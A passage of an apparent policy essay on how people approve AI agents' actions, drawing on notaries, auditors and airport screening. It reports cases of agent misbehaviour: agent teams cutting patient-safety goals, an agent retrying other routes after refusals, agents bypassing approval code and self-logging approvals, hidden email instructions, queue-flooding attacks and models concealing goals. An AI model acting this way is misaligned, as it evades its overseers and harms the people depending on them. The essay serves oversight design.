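In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these failures come from how companies design agents. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Companies measure agents mainly by speed and accuracy, and treat oversight as a separate task for the user.

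The paper also warns that supervising an automated system gradually makes people worse at supervising it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more the system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A developer who has stopped writing code may slowly lose the knowledge needed to judge an agent's code, whereas a notary who reads deeds every day keeps practising the skill needed to check them.

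Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing deliberately before important decisions, rotating approvers, and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, so it does not measure how fast approvers of AI agents lose their skills. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence against a simple decline in those skills, at least over several hundred sessions.

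### The moral crumple zone

When an approved action goes wrong, the record shows who approved it. That person often becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the person nearest the accident may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company that built it.

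One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but those errors don't fully explain the crash. The sensors had failed, the cockpit signals were confusing, and automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

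A developer who approves the build command with the malicious part could end up in the same position. An investigator would find that the developer had clearly approved a clear request, and the company that designed the prompt could point out that it had asked. The idea does not apply to every approver. A relationship manager who leaves corruption allegations out of a briefing has plenty of control and deserves the blame.

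Testing approvers can help tell these cases apart. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If most competent people would make the same mistake in the same conditions, dismissing the person who made it is unlikely to stop the next person from repeating it, and the company would do better to change the conditions.

### Teams of AI agents with a safety lead

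Blame is also hard to place when several people could have stopped an action and all assumed someone else would. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a version of this problem in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made that goal impossible to meet, so the agents had to choose between them.

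Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software for harm, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. On this task, neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety.

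Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. Adding a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve was the most reliable remedy. UBS and Mossack Fonseca showed a similar pattern, with each holding the other responsible for knowing who owned the companies.

The resemblance is only an analogy, because no people took part in the experiment. The agents did not get tired, fear for their jobs or earn a fee for approving, and their training to stay within an assigned task may explain much of their behaviour. A human safety lead could still develop approval fatigue, or depend for promotion on the manager whose project is late. The lead in the experiment could also repair the software, while a person who approves an agent's actions can often only accept or refuse them.

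## What an approval rule for AI agents can take from gatekeeper regimes

A manager who approves an AI agent's payments does much the same job as a notary who approves property sales. Nearly every request is harmless, so careful checking rarely finds a problem. The people who pay the approver usually want the request approved, since the notary's client wants to buy the flat and the manager's employer wants the agent's work done. Both approvers also rely on the party they are checking for the facts, since the agent writes the summary of its own payment and the client explains where his money came from.

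In both jobs a wrong approval may come to light late or never, though this happens less with agents. If an agent fails to pay a supplier, the supplier complains within weeks, whereas nobody complains about a flat bought with stolen money. But if an agent introduces a security flaw into software or copies customer records to the wrong place, years may pass before anyone notices.

### Where the comparison breaks down

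Inspectors of law firms tend to reward paperwork, but they have only a file to inspect and can't replay a lawyer's meeting with a client. Their tendency is a weaker warning for agents, because a company can record each of an agent's actions and can often repeat the same request in a test environment. An inspector could then see what the approver saw and how long they looked, and could ask a second person to decide the same case. Much depends on who keeps the record, however, because a log that an agent writes itself and nothing else can confirm deserves about as much trust as a client's account of himself. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), agents keep such logs by default and often record their own approvals too.

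A company can also make an agent unable to act without approval. The invented consultants who wanted a shell company could write to another provider after a refusal, but an agent that can pay only through one payment system has no alternative. This weakens the lesson that a rule is only as strict as the most lenient approver. Many current systems, however, don't make approval impossible to bypass. *Mandato* (2026) explains that the code that decides whether an agent may act is often the same code that acts, so a faulty connection or a manipulated agent can bypass the limits. It proposes digitally signed mandates, modelled partly on the civil law of agency, which the agent's own code could not override. These would stop the agent from seeking a more lenient approver, but the company could still appoint one or sign a wider mandate.

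Agents also produce far more work than any notary's clients. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses Anthropic's published figures to estimate how much of the company's internal agent activity people review. Automated monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. That means people review at most about one record in a million. They do so to find misbehaviour, not to approve actions in advance, but the figures show that a notary's practice of reading every deed can't be a model for most of what agents do.

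An agent may be mistaken, whereas a launderer sets out to deceive. If an agent misreads an account number, anyone who compares the payment with the invoice can see the error. Simple checks should therefore catch agents' mistakes more often than they catch launderers, who prepare for them, so the lesson that complete paperwork proves little applies less strongly to agents. This advantage disappears when a fraudster hides instructions in an email that the agent reads, because the request then comes from someone who intends to deceive. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that AI models are getting better at concealing goals that their developers did not intend.

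Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, compares financial auditors with firms that test or certify AI systems. Both help outsiders who know much less than the company under review. But auditors apply settled concepts, while experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means in an AI system. New testing firms also have no reputation to lose, and may win business by giving generous certificates. She therefore rejects strict liability for these firms, which would make them pay for harm however careful they had been. She prefers public disclosure of testing methods and rules on accreditation and independence.

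Her objection to strict liability is stronger for a change to thousands of lines of code, where competent reviewers may disagree about whether the change is safe, than for a single payment, where "the right supplier and the right amount" is a clear standard.

### Fewer requests and more time for each

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many approval prompts than early in a session, which is a reason to ask people to approve only serious actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software then blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

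In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and five reviewers work eight hours each. The reviewers can check every action, or software can select 200 for them to check, including eight of the harmful ones.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the selected 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each action | 14 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Harmful actions the reviewers see | 10 | 8 |
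| Assumed catch rate | 20% | 75% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless actions blocked, if reviewers wrongly refuse 1% | About 100 | About 2 |

The same five people stop three times as many harmful actions when they review fewer requests. But if 12 minutes raised the catch rate only to 25%, they would stop two harmful actions, no more than before. This could happen because Yan's participants did no better with ten requests than with 18, and British senior managers approved risky politicians even though they had few cases to consider.

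Apart from having extra time, reviewers may do better because harmful actions make up 4% of the selected list instead of 0.1% of all actions. People are much more likely to miss a target when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

When reviewers read only selected actions, two harmful ones a day go ahead among the 9,800 that nobody reads. If the reviewers spent four extra hours a day on a random sample of 20 of those actions, they would find a harmful one only about once every 245 days.

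An attacker can also hide a malicious action in a long approval queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who buries one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded, although it began to work once the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that fatigue follows a particular curve, so it shows how flooding a reviewer could work but not how often it would.

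Whoever chooses the 200 actions will be tempted to leave out those that might delay profitable work, as relationship managers were when they rated politicians low risk. A rule could limit such omissions by naming some actions that always need a person's approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions they will not delegate to agents, such as starting large training runs or deploying a model internally. A fixed list is easy to inspect, but it will include some harmless actions and miss new dangers.

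### Time and authority to refuse

Luther Denis, the IT worker who fronted British firms, could neither investigate the firms nor stop them. To avoid putting approvers in his position, a rule would have to give them time to investigate a request and the power to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers should also be able to withdraw an agent's access to its tools and reverse actions that are not yet final.

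Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for telling users that they are "always in control" of its agent because the agent asks permission before important actions. According to a summary on a Social Science Research Council website, the research was based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and found that effective oversight requires users to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it and intervene in time. A permission prompt gives a biologist some control, but it may not provide the knowledge needed to use that control.

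Giving approvers more time makes agents wait longer. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that pays for fast agents will be tempted to hurry approvers, so a workload limit is of little use if a manager can waive it whenever a project is late.

Approvers also need protection from employers who resent a refusal, and most current AI rules don't provide it. A rule could forbid employers to punish refusals made in good faith. An approver could then refuse everything without risk, so the company would have to measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, and protect only approvers who can give a reason for refusing.

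### Who pays the approver

The loan-officer experiments found that people judge less carefully when they earn more for approving. Changing who chooses and pays the approver can help, as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found for auditors in Gujarat, India.

Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, often for less than it cost to take the readings. In the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit.

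The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new arrangement, which gave each plant a randomly chosen auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

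A company could imitate this by having a separate department assign and pay the approvers, so that the manager who wants a payment approved can't choose who reviews it. These approvers may know less about the project and take longer. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether separate pay would be enough without the repeat readings. It is also easier to measure pollution again than to check whether a business decision was wise.

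### Facts from another source

Senior managers at British banks often relied on summaries from staff who wanted the customer's business. An approver who reads only an agent's account of its own work has the same problem. For a payment, the approver should see the original invoice and the supplier's existing bank details. For a change to files, the file system should produce the list of changes, as it does in the system Zhong and colleagues built.

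Langenbucher describes what can happen when a checker relies on documents from the party it is checking. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone, and the certificate did not protect patients in either country. A patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that TÜV had no general duty to inspect those records or visit unannounced. German courts cleared the company, but French courts found it negligent. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

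*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the recipient of an agent's action, such as a bank receiving a payment order, should issue a receipt that neither the agent nor its operator can forge. This would solve the problem of agents keeping their own records. But the receipt comes after the action, and it proves that a payment took place without showing that the payment was sensible. It is closer to the work of an American notary, who witnesses a signature, than to that of a civil-law notary, who approves a deed.

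Independent evidence takes time to collect and may be confidential. An approver who can open invoices, bank records and customers' files can also misuse them, so the company would have to limit and record that access.

### Refusals that other approvers can see

A company formation firm that turned away a fictitious consultant had no routine way to warn the next firm. One developer's AI agent responded to several refusals by trying another route. An approver who could see the earlier refusals and the reasons for them would know to ask whether the new request would have the same effect.

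This requires a reliable way to tell that two requests come from the same agent or user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews several proposals, including one by Chan and colleagues for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An American Banker opinion article, *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, suggests that anti-money-laundering rules might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. An identifier can show which customer is responsible for an agent, but if that customer is a shell company, the bank still has to find out who owns it.

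Sharing refusals can also spread mistakes. If one approver wrongly refuses a payment to an honest supplier, others may do the same without checking, much as Mossack Fonseca followed HSBC in accepting Rami Makhlouf. A shared record should include the facts behind the refusal, and the supplier should be able to correct them. The record should also expire, or an early misunderstanding could count against the supplier for years.

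### What happens when nobody answers

Under Britain's consent regime, a solicitor can go ahead with a reported transaction if the authorities don't reply in time. That is a poor model for an agent's irreversible actions, which should wait until someone has reviewed them.

Waiting for approval can also harm people, such as a customer who needs a refund or a patient whose appointment an agent was arranging. Sometimes the harm can't be undone, for instance when an agent must wait to disconnect a computer that a hacker is using to steal data. A rule could authorize a few protective actions in advance, if they are narrow and easy to reverse.

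Denying unanswered requests by default may also tempt approvers to clear the queue by approving requests without reading them. Publishing how many requests are waiting, and for how long, would make a shortage of reviewers harder to hide.

### Patterns across many approvals

Spain's central unit finds suspicious sequences of deeds that no single notary could see. Companies need to compare their agents' actions in a similar way. If a company requires approval for payments above €10,000, an agent could make twelve payments of €9,000 to the same new account without approval. Each payment would look ordinary, but a search by recipient would show the €108,000 total.

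The Spanish unit usually receives a deed after the parties have signed, while software could compare an agent's payments before they leave the account. This comparison would be most useful across several companies, since a fraudster may target all of them, but sharing the data would expose information about the companies and their customers. The shared data would also be a valuable target for hackers.

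Central monitoring still requires people who can respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. They also calculate that a team reviewing 50 cases a week would need about 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags. The team could probably work faster in an emergency, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in a few hours. An AI monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agents it watches.

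### Planting test cases

British law firms improved their written policies faster than their scrutiny of clients' money, so inspecting documents is not enough. A company can measure scrutiny by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the approvers refuse. Reid and colleagues recommend this test, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the results to governments. They found that companies had begun to test their automated monitors this way, but nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

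Suppose the company in the example plants 50 harmful actions over 20 working days, disguised as ordinary requests. The software selects 40 of them for review, and the reviewers refuse 30. The software catches 80% of the planted actions and the reviewers refuse 75% of those they see, so together they stop 60%. The payment system must recognize the planted actions so that it never carries out one that a reviewer approves. Reviewing two extra requests a day takes the reviewers 24 minutes in total, or 1% of their time.

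With only 40 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%, so they could be stopping about five to seven of the eight harmful actions they see each day. That is precise enough to distinguish them from reviewers who catch only 20%. With 400 planted cases and the same score, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

Forty cases are far too few to compare individuals, because each of the five reviewers sees only eight. Even if all five caught 75% in the long run, there would be a 45% chance that at least one caught half or fewer of their eight, and a manager who disciplined that person would be punishing them for bad luck.

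Airports have much more experience with such tests. Many use software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether the threat was real. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that a minimally reliable score required about 100 images per screener, and a score with consequences for the screener's job required roughly twice as many. If five reviewers shared two planted cases a day, each would need 250 working days to see 100. The number needed for AI approvals could be quite different, because it depends on how much reviewers vary and how hard the cases are.

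Screeners who did well on planted images also found more of the prohibited items that undercover testers tried to bring through security. But they found only 79% of those items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images, some of which look artificial. A score of 75% on planted requests therefore probably overstates the share of real ones that a company's reviewers catch.

Planted cases can also make people more alert. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searching a screen of letters for a rare target found more of the real targets when the researchers added extra ones and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit applied mostly to targets that resembled the planted ones. Reviewers who see many fake invoices might therefore get better at spotting fake invoices but no better at noticing a leaked password. The company would need to vary the cases and replace them regularly,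 or reviewers would learn to recognize them.

A reviewer who refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends scoring false alarms as well as misses, which requires cases that experts have already confirmed are harmless. Companies can also watch for warning signs in everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex requests, and Yu and colleagues recommend rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals. These signs are easier to collect than test results but harder to interpret.

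A company that writes its own tests will be tempted to make them easy. An outside inspector could supply the cases instead, as happens in the United States, where clinical laboratories must analyse samples without knowing the expected results. The inspector would need to understand the company's systems well enough to write believable requests, and would have to keep those requests secret.

### Alternatives to approval

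Another view is that lawmakers should make the company that runs an agent pay for the harm it causes, and let the company decide whether human approval is worth the cost. Liability should work better for agents than it does for laundering, because an agent's victims often know that they have lost money and whom to blame, so a bad decision is more likely to be discovered. A rule that requires approval may make the company pay for approvals that prevent no harm, while liability lets it choose the cheapest safeguard that works.

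Liability still does little about harm that nobody traces to the agent or that exceeds what the company can pay. It is also hard to set a legal standard of care, because developers and deployers can't fully anticipate what an agent will do (Herbosch 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*). *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes judging developers by whether they built in specific features that help people supervise the agent, such as clear statements of uncertainty before a consequential decision. A court or inspector could easily check for these features, but a developer could meet the standard by displaying a confidence score that nobody reads.

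The law is unsettled too. Langenbucher notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover harm caused by software, such as injury, property damage and data loss, but they would not obviously help a business whose agent had paid a fraudster.

Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than requiring approval wherever the company can define the task narrowly. If an agent can pay only existing suppliers, and only up to the amount of a matching order, it can't send the company's savings to a stranger, however tired the approver is. Reid and colleagues observe that tight limits also confine agents to routine, procedural work. A company that wants a general-purpose assistant will keep making exceptions, and someone has to approve those. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA software that works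 out what new access a proposed change to an agent's permissions would allow, then holds the change for a person to review. People then approve changes to the limits, which are much rarer than actions.

Being able to undo an action protects against mistakes that the approver would have missed. A company can keep old versions of files, or hold payments to new accounts for a day. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and nobody can take back a secret that an agent has published.

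These measures could prevent more harm than approval does in the example, where reviewers stop six of the ten harmful actions and four go ahead. Suppose limits make four of the ten impossible, and staff notice and undo three more. Only three would then do lasting harm, even without any approvals. If people also reviewed the most serious remaining actions and stopped 60% of the harmful ones, as before, the number doing lasting harm would fall to an average of about one a day. Approval is then most useful for actions that the company can neither rule out nor reverse, such as a large first payment to a supplier abroad.
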